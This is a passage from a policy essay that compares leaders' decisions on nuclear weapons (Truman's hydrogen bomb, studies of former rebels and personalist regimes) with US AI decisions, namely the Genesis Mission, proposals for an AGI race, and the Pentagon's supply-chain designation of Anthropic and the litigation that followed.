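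That conclusion assumes that building the weapon was the risky option. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, set out both sides' arguments in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. Advocates expected the Soviets to start a secret program whatever Washington did, so they thought forgoing the Super would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. Anyone who believed this would have seen refusing as the riskier choice. The index supports this point, because Ronald Reagan is among its ten most risk-accepting leaders since 1870, and Stam thinks Reagan's riskiest choice was probably his offer of nuclear disarmament to Mikhail Gorbachev. A more risk-accepting president than Truman might have been more likely to refuse the Super.

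The most plausible substitute for Truman was Thomas Dewey, the Republican he had narrowly beaten in 1948, and there is little reason to expect that Dewey would have sided with Oppenheimer. Dewey would have faced the same pressures as Truman. Congress was about to demand action, the Soviets had the atomic bomb, and a president who refused to pursue the hydrogen bomb would be blamed if the Soviets built it first. If approval instead led to a more dangerous arms race, the harm would be spread over decades and hard to trace to one president's decision.

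Still, the range of advice shows that Truman was wrong to say he had no choice. Three of the five commissioners and all eight advisers at the October meeting had described another course, and York later judged the scientists basically correct. A different president could realistically have tried the secret approach to Moscow first, as Dean and Strauss proposed, but both men would have gone ahead with the bomb if that failed. As with Vietnam, replacing the president would more likely have changed the timing than the outcome.

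### Former rebels and the bomb

A single case reveals little about how often the leader matters, so political scientists have compared leaders who sought nuclear weapons with those who did not. In *When Leaders Matter*, a paper that later appeared in the *Journal of Politics*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013) studied 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000 to find out whether former rebels were more likely to pursue the bomb. They counted as a rebel anyone who had tried to overthrow a government before taking office, including nonviolent campaigners such as Jawaharlal Nehru and resistance leaders such as Charles de Gaulle.

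They expected former rebels to be more likely to seek nuclear weapons, for two reasons. People who have fought for independence, or for control of a state, know how easily governments fall, so they value a weapon that deters invasion and distrust allies who promise protection. Former rebels are also more willing to take risks, partly because risk-takers are more likely to rebel and partly because those who reach office have seen a gamble succeed. Both reasons fit Mao Zedong, who had won a civil war from a weak position and told colleagues in 1958 that without the bomb other countries would not take China's words seriously.

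The main result is that, with other factors held equal, former rebels were 542% more likely than other leaders to pursue nuclear weapons in a given year, or 6.42 times as likely. The underlying chances were nearly 25% for a former rebel and about 4% for anyone else.

Those chances are much higher than for an ordinary leader in an ordinary year. Leaders pursued nuclear weapons in 3.1% of the years in the data, and the list contains 41 leaders in 16 countries. Fuhrmann and Horowitz calculated the 25% and 4% for a leader who had spent no time in office without pursuing the bomb, and they acknowledge that this raises both figures. Based on their coefficients, one year in office without a program would cut the chances to about 4% and 0.5%, though the ratio between them would stay large.

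Former rebels account for about 36% of the leader-years. If they were 6.42 times as likely as others to pursue the bomb and the overall rate was 3.1%, the yearly rates would be about 7% for former rebels and 1% for everyone else. An intelligence agency that predicted a bomb program every year a former rebel held office would be wrong about 93% of the time. The ratio is somewhat smaller in the raw data for the 1980s, with programs in 8.4% of former rebels' years and 2.2% of other leaders' years.

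The ratio also changes with the situation. Logit, the method behind these estimates, holds the odds ratio constant, here at about 8, but the same odds ratio changes the probability by different amounts depending on the starting probability. The first two rows of the table use Fuhrmann and Horowitz's estimates for a typical case and for West Germany in 1974, whose chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, had never been a rebel. The third row applies the same odds ratio to an invented case in which almost any leader would want the bomb.

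| Situation | Chance without a former rebel | Chance with a former rebel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical case | 4% | 25% | 6.4 |
| West Germany, 1974 | 28% | 76% | 2.7 |
| Nearly forced choice | 90% | 99% | 1.1 |

The choice of leader shifts the chance by 48 percentage points in West Germany's row, but by only 9 in the last row. The formula produces this pattern, so it is not an empirical finding, but it matches Dyson's argument that leaders differ most when several options look reasonable. It also helps reconcile the statistics with Truman's case, because a country that already had the atomic bomb, a weapons laboratory and a newly armed rival was probably close to the last row.

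Truman's decision is not in the data because the researchers drop a country once it has the bomb. The only American leader on their list is Franklin Roosevelt, in 1945. They report that keeping nuclear-armed states in the sample does not affect the result. But nearly all their evidence concerns countries seeking a first bomb, and Truman already had atomic bombs when he was deciding whether to develop the hydrogen bomb.

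### Research that nobody approved

Like AI, nuclear weapons depend on years of gradual work by scientists and engineers, and some of that work goes ahead without a leader's approval. In 1969, members of India's Atomic Energy Commission decided to build a small reactor without asking Prime Minister Indira Gandhi. Fuhrmann and Horowitz distinguish such research from the decision to build a bomb, which they say leaders generally make themselves. As far as they know, no country has launched a "concerted and sustained effort" to build nuclear weapons without its leader's backing.

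If that is right, scientists can gradually bring a weapon within reach, but a leader still has to decide to commit the money and accept the sanctions, lost allies or air strikes that may follow. The Super followed this pattern, with slow research from 1946 and Truman's commitment in 1950.

However, the claim is partly a matter of definition. An effort without political backing is unlikely to be concerted or sustained, so researchers may not count it as a program. For example, Fuhrmann and Horowitz record India as pursuing nuclear weapons from 1964 to 1966 and again from 1972, so they count 1969, the year of the unapproved reactor decision, as a year without a program. That may be the right way to code a leader's intentions, but it means their data cannot show how far unapproved research narrows a leader's later options, for instance by making a bomb cheap and quick to build by the time anyone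 asks for permission.

### Personalist regimes

In *Making it Personal* (2012), which covers 1946 to 2009, Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks looked for the same kind of effect in regimes. Earlier researchers had compared democracies with all dictatorships and found that regime type hardly mattered. Way and Weeks separated personalist regimes from the rest, using the eight-question index that Weeks had used to study military disputes.

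They argue that personalist dictators gain more from the bomb than other rulers. A strong conventional army could protect such a dictator from invasion, but its generals could also overthrow him. Saddam Hussein feared a coup so much that he limited communication even between senior officers. Nuclear weapons also offer protection, but they depend on scientists, who are much less able to seize power. These dictators also have fewer colleagues who can stop them from spending money on a nuclear program. North Korea funded its program while many of its people starved.

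Because scholars disagree about when some nuclear programs began and whether others were programs at all, Way and Weeks ran every test on two lists of programs. One list dates South Africa's program from 1971, and the other dates it from 1974. Egypt and Libya appear on only one list, and Yugoslavia and Sweden only on the other. Personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4% or 7% of their years, depending on the list, compared with 2.7% or 2.1% for other regimes. The difference remained after they controlled for neighbors, military resources and wealth. It also appeared when they counted countries that had only explored the option, such as Switzerland.

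Counting years of pursuit gives more weight to a country that tries for decades and fails than to one that succeeds quickly. One of the lists, for example, has Libya pursuing the bomb from 1970 to 2003. Way and Weeks therefore separately estimated how likely a country without a program is to start one in a given year, dropping each country once it had started. In the first version of this test, personalist regimes were about 2.5 times as likely as other regimes to start a program.

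This result is more relevant to single decisions, but it is weaker. It rests on 17 program starts in one list and 15 in the other, and in some versions of the test it is significant only at the 10% level. With so few cases, reclassifying two or three governments could change the estimate considerably. Personalist regimes probably start more nuclear programs, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

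### Could the countries explain the leaders?

Countries that have been through civil war or foreign occupation tend to have leaders who were once rebels. Such countries may also want nuclear weapons whoever governs them. If so, the country's history led to both the former rebel's rise to power and the bomb program, and a different leader would have made the same choice.

The list of leaders partly supports this objection. It marks 29 of the 41 as former rebels, and 14 of those governed France or Yugoslavia, where many politicians of the period had resisted the German occupation. Six of the Yugoslavs held the presidency for about a year each in the 1980s. It is hard to believe that each of them separately decided to seek the bomb because of what he had done in the war.

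Fuhrmann and Horowitz anticipated much of this. They weight each leader by days in office, so short terms count for less, and they report that leaving out all the French leaders makes no significant difference. The result holds when they control for recent civil war, regime type and leaders who took power irregularly. It also holds when they compare each country only with itself, although that test excludes every country that never sought the bomb and leaves 621 of 6,949 observations. When they count each leader only once, the odds ratio falls from about 8 to about 4, which is still large. When they add personalist regimes to their main model, the odds ratio is about 7 for former rebels and just under 3 for personalist regimes, and only the first is statistically significant at the 5% level.

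None of these tests can rule out a national mood that changed over time and favored both former rebels and the bomb. On balance, the evidence supports a real link between a leader's past and the pursuit of nuclear weapons, but the effect is probably smaller than 542%. *Rebel With A Bomb* (2015), Fuhrmann and Horowitz's later summary for general readers, gives an example with a smaller effect. It estimates that putting a former rebel in charge of Ukraine in 1994 would have raised the country's chance of seeking the bomb from 9% to 38%, or about fourfold.

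### Leaders who do not calculate

The studies of rebels and dictators mostly assume that leaders weigh what they might gain against what they might lose. In *Leaders’ national identity conceptions and nuclear choices*, a chapter of *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans doubts that leaders can do this when deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. He argues that they fall back on their basic picture of their own nation, because the consequences are too uncertain, the decision is unlike any routine one, and few people can restrain the person making it.

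Hymans classifies leaders' views of their nation by whether they see it as sharing some larger identity with its main rival or as simply opposed to it, and whether they think it is naturally at least the rival's equal or naturally below it. He calls leaders who see stark opposition and claim at least equal standing "oppositional nationalists," and expects them to want the bomb. Their sense of opposition brings fear, which makes threats look larger and creates an urge to act quickly, while their claim to equal standing brings pride.

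If Hymans's theory is right, the case for relying on accountability is weaker. The threat of losing office restrains a leader who compares outcomes, but may have little effect on one who feels that his nation's survival and standing require a weapon. A written warning would also do less than the test of known danger assumes, because a frightened leader takes in new information poorly. However, the theory is based on fewer countries than the statistical studies. Fuhrmann and Horowitz point out that Hymans drew his conclusions from four: Argentina, Australia, France and India.

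Way and Weeks cite Hymans's later argument that regimes run through personal patronage take longer to complete nuclear projects. They agree that rulers who weaken their armies for fear of a coup are likely to damage their weapons programs in similar ways. The dictators most likely to order a bomb may therefore be among the least able to build one. But Way and Weeks also classify Stalin as a personalist dictator with a highly developed bureaucracy, and his scientists tested an atomic bomb four years after the Americans did.

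## Launching a national AI project

On 24 November 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up scientific research with AI. The order, published as *Launching the Genesis Mission* in the Federal Register (2025), calls for a national effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. It is a much smaller step than Truman's order of January 1950, although its date, presidential signature and comparison to the Manhattan Project make the two look similar.

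### What Trump ordered

Trump gave the job to the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories. Its secretary, Chris Wright, has to build a shared computing system called the American Science and Security Platform. The platform should connect the laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data, AI models trained for particular sciences, and AI agents, which are programs that can carry out a series of tasks such as proposing a hypothesis and testing it. Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, directs the mission, and the president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies.

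Wright had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems in fields such as fusion energy and semiconductors, and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one of them. But the order sets no budget, and it applies only as far as Congress provides funds. It also doesn't require anyone to build a general-purpose model that could compete with leading companies' models.

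Gil has complained that people miss the mission's focus on using AI for science and engineering. It is "AI for something," he said in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*. Scientists on the platform choose from existing frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. The department's partners include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). The government is therefore mostly a customer in the race to build the most capable model.

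In September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A White House website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, now says the country is in a race for Super Intelligence. The site calls Genesis the "SI-for-Science initiative," but the program's task has not changed.

### Money and machines after a year

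By late November 2026 about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to Genesis, and companies another $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help. These figures come from FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, in which Gil called the mission "limited by funding." Both chambers of Congress had rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would instead allow about $468 million for the department's Genesis work.

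Most of the visible activity is ordinary research funding. The department has started 297 projects, chosen from more than 5,000 proposals, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. The largest announced by July was a three-year, $60 million nuclear energy project. Some of the work is military. The list of problems now includes designing weapons components faster, and the Defense Department plans to contribute more than $1.3 billion in the next fiscal year, as FedScoop reported in *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The platform debuted in July in a pre-recorded video.

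Genesis has little computing power of its own so far. Its first dedicated supercomputer, Lux, opened to scientists in November 2026 with just over 4,000 AI chips, and half of its time goes to Genesis, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026). That is equivalent to about 2,000 chips running full time. Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago wants a center with 100,000 chips, but in July it was still asking companies how they might help build it. Smith (2026) reports in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* that the first phase alone would need at least $6 billion of private money, more than Genesis has in firm commitments from companies.

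Some of this would probably have happened without Trump's order. Argonne, the chipmaker Nvidia and the software company Oracle announced a 100,000-chip machine on 28 October 2025, four weeks before he signed the order (UChicago News, *Department of Energy announces partnership with Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle*). The agreement to build Lux dates from about the same time.

### Proposals for a race to AGI

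Two earlier proposals went much further than Genesis. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress*. The report's first key recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that matches or exceeds human ability in every cognitive domain. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

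The Commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that lets the government have its orders filled before those of a supplier's other customers.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, as he wrote in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought it would follow frightening demonstrations of AI and perhaps the discovery of Chinese spies in American labs. The project would probably resemble defense contracting more than outright nationalization. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

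| | Genesis Mission | Commission's proposal | Aschenbrenner's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Faster science with AI | Acquire AGI in a declared race | Build superintelligence ahead of China |
| Who builds the leading models | Companies, as before | Companies under long government contracts | Merged labs in a project tied to the military |
| Public money | More than $5 billion committed | No sum named | Trillions of dollars |
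| Who must act | The president, with Congress controlling funds | Congress | Washington and the labs together |

Aschenbrenner presented a national project as a forecast, but he also argued for it. His first reason was security, since he doubted that any private company could keep China's intelligence services from stealing a model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a later study of how to run such an effort, also says that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, but it warns that a national project would not be easy to set up or secure. Even if both are right about the spies, the government could guard the labs without merging them or joining a race.

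His second reason was that no single chief executive should command systems this powerful. He thought that courts, elections and military law had restrained governments for centuries, while the labs' special governance arrangements "collapsed the first time they were tested." This argument is stronger, because a president answers to more people than a founder with most of the votes does. But it depends on the government keeping those checks in place. Aschenbrenner points out that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's leaders.

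Aschenbrenner also called the project inevitable. If he is right, the launch fails the test of whether someone else would have chosen differently, since any president would eventually order it. Who is president could still affect when the project starts and how well it runs. Aschenbrenner thinks an early start would be better because it would give officials time to organize and secure the project before the most dangerous period.

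So far events support him only weakly. He imagined Congress appropriating trillions, and Congress has balked at $1.2 billion. But the dates he gave have not passed, and in his own account the atomic bomb project also started slowly. After Albert Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, the government set up a committee, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000. The full effort began only in December 1941. Genesis could turn out to be a similar early step, but it would need a different purpose as well as more money.

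### What China's leaders have decided

The case for a race depends partly on whether China is racing. Xi Jinping has made AI a national priority and promotes it personally. During a visit to a Beijing technology park in February 2026, he told officials and entrepreneurs to use China's advantage in concentrating resources on major projects, according to a New York Times report relayed by the Greek news site enikos.gr in *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*. The report also cites economists' estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The government and state banks promised hundreds of billions more in 2025, and Beijing's city government gives companies in the park free computing.

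The money mostly serves a different goal from the Commission's. According to the same account, China's leaders prioritize using AI in factories, hospitals and schools over building AGI. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likewise describes officials as focused on domestic use they can monitor and steer. They want AI tools to reach 90% of Chinese society by 2030 but haven't explained how they will measure this, the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reports in *चीन का मिशन एआई*.

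China's 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, puts technological self-reliance at the center of economic strategy, and Xi has told the financial system to invest more in advanced technology, according to the Hindustan Times' *Xi-Trump meeting*. Separate developers still compete within this system, an arrangement that Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls "managed pluralism." When the state newspaper Global Times praised the new open model Kimi K3, Chen and Gu (2026), in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, presented it as one member of a "China team."

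There is no public sign that Xi has ordered a single state project to build the most capable model. He steers AI development through plans, funding and direction of companies. His character may still affect how much risk China takes, but through many moderate choices, much as a chief executive's character affects a company's risk when he cuts testing time at every stage.

An unannounced project is possible, since most of the American government did not know about the Manhattan Project. A Chinese project would need many advanced chips, which US export bans have made scarce in China. If Xi wanted such a project, few people could stop him. The Commission considers it unlikely that anyone could dissuade him from actions that risk a catastrophic conflict. It was writing about war, and its official task is to study the security risks of trade with China, but Xi would presumably face as little opposition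 to an order on AI.

### Whether a visible project would provoke China

Opponents of a declared race worry that it would push China into starting one too. Beijing can treat American companies' work as at least partly commercial, but a government program to acquire AGI first would look more like preparation for using it against rivals. China might respond by moving faster with less testing, as the trailing state does in Stafford and colleagues' model when hostility is high. It might also try to sabotage the project. Even Aschenbrenner, who favors the project, expects the government to have to defend data centers against sabotage or "outright attack."

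Two cases from China's history support this worry to some extent. The Hindustan Times, citing an analysis in Fortune, reports that China developed its own nuclear and missile technology after the Soviet Union withdrew its experts in the 1960s. It also built its own space station after American law kept it out of the International Space Station. In both cases, though, China was reacting to the loss of foreign help or access, and export controls on chips already put that kind of pressure on its leaders. Neither case shows how they would respond to a rival's announcement.

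Genesis probably provoked little, because much of China's state funding for AI came before it. Chinese officials also see AI as the main battleground of their rivalry with the United States already, as Mint reports in *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). But the same article says the people building and regulating China's leading models don't think they have yet created this century's nuclear weapon. An American crash program could change their minds, since a government that spends hundreds of billions of dollars on AGI evidently believes AGI is close. On balance, the risk of provocation is a serious objection to the Commission's plan, though a weak one to Genesis.

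### What an order adds to private spending

At their peaks, the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of US economic output, or about $100 billion a year today, according to Aschenbrenner's figures, cited in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Private investment in American AI reached $285 billion in 2025, according to New York Times figures cited by enikos.gr. Investors were already spending nearly three times as much as the Manhattan Project at its peak, without any president ordering it. If the Genesis agencies and companies spent everything they have promised in a single year, the total would be less than 3% of that private investment.

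But only the government can supply some resources. Genesis gives researchers access to federal scientific data, described in the order as the world's largest collection, and to laboratories that handle classified work. The Commission's DX rating would go further, because it could move scarce chips from one buyer to another without any extra spending. A president who can also bring rival labs into one organization has real influence over AI development, even if his budget is much smaller than theirs.

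### Where the gamble lies

Trump's order was easy to issue and would be easy to reverse. Its safeguards cover cybersecurity, classified data and export controls, and it contains no sign that he was accepting a known risk of catastrophe. If Genesis fails, the main loss will be money. The launch has a clear date and was under Trump's personal control, but it resembles a decision to go to war in few other ways.

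Later budgets could commit the country much more deeply, but hundreds of legislators vote on them, so one leader's willingness to take risks matters less. Congress's response to the $1.2 billion request shows that even a president's flagship program can stall there.

Aschenbrenner describes a more dangerous choice that could arise once a project is under way. In his scenario, safety tests on a new system give ambiguous results, and the project could delay its next training run by three months to learn more. Then intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. Whoever decides whether to wait would be acting on a specific date, after a warning, and with command of a single organization. A serious mistake might be impossible to reverse.

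A merged project would also make more depend on that one person. Suppose three companies each consider a training run with a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and each has an even chance of being led by someone careful enough to cancel it. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.975³, or 7.3%. With one project and one run, it falls to 2.5%. This reduction in risk is the best argument for merging the labs, and Aschenbrenner makes a version of it when he says that the labs would need to coordinate to slow down.

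However, the merged project's total risk is either zero or 5%, depending on who is in charge. With three companies, replacing one reckless leader with a careful one cuts the risk only from 9.7% to 4.9%. The merged project would also have more money and chips, and might attempt something more dangerous. If its run carried a risk above about 14.6%, nearly three times that of a company's run, merging would make disaster more likely. The example leaves out China, whose own runs would add risk in either case.

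### How well the nuclear findings transfer

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Statistics on which leaders seek nuclear weapons are hard to apply to AI mainly because nuclear programs needed a leader's backing, while AI companies reached the frontier with private money. A leader's past as a rebel may help predict whether he would order a crash AI project despite the threat of sanctions or attack, but it is much less useful for predicting whether his country will have advanced AI.

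Coding the cases would also be hard. A researcher who went by official language would record the start of an American AI project in November 2025, because the president compared it to the Manhattan Project, while one who required a sustained effort to build the most capable model would record no start. As with nuclear program starts, the choice of definition alone could change a study's result.

The finding about personalist dictators applies least well to AI. Part of Way and Weeks's explanation was that scientists threaten such rulers less than generals do. Aschenbrenner thinks the head of a private lab with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government. A dictator who believed that would have reason to fear his AI developers as much as his generals, and to prefer many supervised uses of AI to one very powerful system in someone else's hands. China's policy fits that pattern,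 but there is also a simpler possible explanation. The country's population is shrinking and aging, and its factories and hospitals will need robots to replace retiring workers.

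## Taking control of an AI developer

Xi Jinping can steer China's AI companies without owning them. An American president has weaker tools, and in early 2026 Trump's administration used or threatened several of them against Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, threatened to make Anthropic supply Claude on the military's terms. Within days, it instead barred the company from defense work.

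### What the two sides wanted

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the basic facts, which neither side disputes, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

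That fall the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

The department did not want a supplier deciding which lawful operations it could carry out. Thayer (2026) defends that position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that military operations become uncertain when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

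The two restrictions were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivery. The department later said its real concern was that Anthropic might secretly train future versions to behave differently.

### Who decided what, and when

| Date in 2026 | Who | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | Requires "any lawful use" terms in all the department's AI contracts |
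| 24 February | Hegseth | Gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree |
| 26 February | Amodei | Refuses in a public statement |
| 27 February | Trump | Orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology |
| 27 February | Hegseth | Orders the "supply chain risk" designation and tells military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic |
| 3 March | Hegseth | Signs the formal designation |

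On 24 February, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier whose products might be open to sabotage. No American company had ever received it, according to Quartz (2026). He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act and use Claude even if Anthropic did not agree, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

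The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, called the two threats contradictory because one treats Claude as essential and the other as dangerous. The threats could still be consistent if officials considered Claude essential without the restrictions and unreliable with them. But the department's conduct doesn't fit a real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

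The two sides disagree about how close they were to agreement before the deadline. The Pentagon told CBS News that it had accepted the two restrictions in principle. Amodei replied that the Pentagon's draft contained loopholes such as "If the Pentagon deems it appropriate." Trump announced his ban at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline.

The designation can be traced to a specific date and person. The evidence that someone else might have chosen differently is also better than for Truman's hydrogen bomb decision. The department had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while both restrictions were in force. Amodei had offered to help move the military to another supplier, and Hegseth had said he had many to choose from. A different secretary with the same policy on lawful uses could have stopped buying Claude instead of making the designation.

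Hegseth personally risked little, because Trump had already announced his own ban and most of the harm would fall on Anthropic and its customers. In other respects, the decision looks less like a decision to go to war, because the designation carried no known chance of catastrophe and a court could reverse it.

### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The older law, Section 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

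In California on 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the Section 3252 designation and both 27 February orders. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the company did not fit the law's definition, that Hegseth had no power to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with it, and that officials had punished it for criticizing the government.

By contrast, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it heard the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

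On 25 September the federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulation under the law, whatever Anthropic's motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

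The courts split largely because the two laws are worded differently, but they also disagreed about motive. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the appeals court rejected that claim. Nearly all the department's supporting documents date from after Hegseth announced the result, and in them the department complains about Anthropic's statements to the press, which supports Lin's finding. But Hegseth first made the threat two days before Amodei publicly refused, and he tied it to the contract terms. The refusal itself was probably part of the reason for the punishment, even if the publicity made it harsher.

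Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that reaches every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. By late November the court had not announced a decision, so Anthropic remained shut out of the department's contracts, while Lin's ruling still protected its other business.

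### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Hegseth never carried out his other threat, to use the Defense Production Act, which would have come closer to taking control of Anthropic. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets a president require companies to accept orders for national defense and fill them before other customers' orders. The president can also direct how companies distribute scarce materials and services. The DX rating that the US-China Commission wanted for AI supplies is part of this system. The government pays for what it orders, and anyone who willfully refuses risks a fine and up to a year in prison.

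The simplest order would have required Anthropic to supply the same Claude that the military already used, without the two contract terms. Anthropic's engineers would not have had to change anything. A more ambitious order would have required the company to train a new model to do things that Claude refuses to do.

Anthropic could have argued against both orders. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. The first exception might have covered the retrained model, and the second the missing contract terms. A court might not have accepted either argument, since judges often defer to the executive on military needs.

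The second order would also have been hard to enforce. In March 2020 Trump used the Defense Production Act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which it did not normally produce, but the company was already preparing to build them with a partner. Reluctant AI researchers, by contrast, could resign or do the work slowly and badly.

Even under a successful order, Anthropic's owners would still have chosen its directors, kept its profits and decided which models to train next. A president who wanted to stop a dangerous training run or move the company's researchers to a military site would need different powers.

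| Tool | What the government gains | What the owners keep |
|---|---|---|
| Order under the Defense Production Act | Goods or services ahead of other customers | Shares, profits and management |
| Supply chain exclusion | Freedom from a supplier it distrusts | The company and its other customers |
| Minority stake without votes | Part of the profits | Control |
| "Golden share" | A veto over certain decisions | Profits and daily management |
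| Full ownership | Profits and control | Compensation |

### Truman and the steel mills

The original Defense Production Act let presidents requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953. Truman could have tried to use it in the spring of 1952, when steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, but his lawyers considered its procedures too slow for the emergency. On 8 April, hours before the strike was due to begin, he instead ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills, relying on his general powers as president.

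Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. The companies sued at once, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither gave Truman that power. Truman returned the mills, and the workers struck for 53 days.

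The seizure fits the tests for a single decision well. Truman gave the order on a known date, and he had an alternative under the Taft-Hartley Act, which let him ask a court to suspend the strike for 80 days, as Dwight Eisenhower did in the steel strike of 1959. Truman disliked that law and had vetoed it in 1947, but Congress overrode him. A different president might well have used it. Truman was described earlier as a cautious leader, so his order also shows that a general score for risk-taking is a poor guide to a single choice.

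Lin considered the steel case in 2026 because Anthropic argued that Trump's order to all federal agencies exceeded his powers in the same way. She rejected that claim because the company had not shown that he clearly lacked constitutional authority for the order. Presidents have more freedom to stop buying from a company than to take it over. Lin still blocked the agencies' ban because it punished speech and gave Anthropic no hearing.

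A court might undo the seizure of an AI developer as quickly as the Supreme Court undid Truman's seizure of the steel mills, but a quick ruling would help less. The government could return the mills intact after eight weeks. Officials who spent eight weeks inside an AI company could copy its models and learn its methods, and no judge could be sure of recovering every copy.

Lawful nationalization would be much harder for a leader to order alone. The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and only Congress can provide the money. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* gives two valuations of the company, both above $1.2 trillion. Buying it for $1.2 trillion would cost about a thousand times the $1.2 billion Congress refused to provide for AI and quantum work at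 the Energy Department.

### Shares instead of seizure

A government can also acquire part of a company by agreement. In June 2026 there were talks about giving the federal government shares in AI companies, and OpenAI reportedly discussed a stake of 5%. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax that AI companies would pay in stock.

If such a tax required shareholders to give up half their shares, the government would own half the company. If it instead required the company to issue the government new shares equal to half the existing ones, the government would own a third. Either stake could give the government considerable control if the shares carried votes, but none if they did not.

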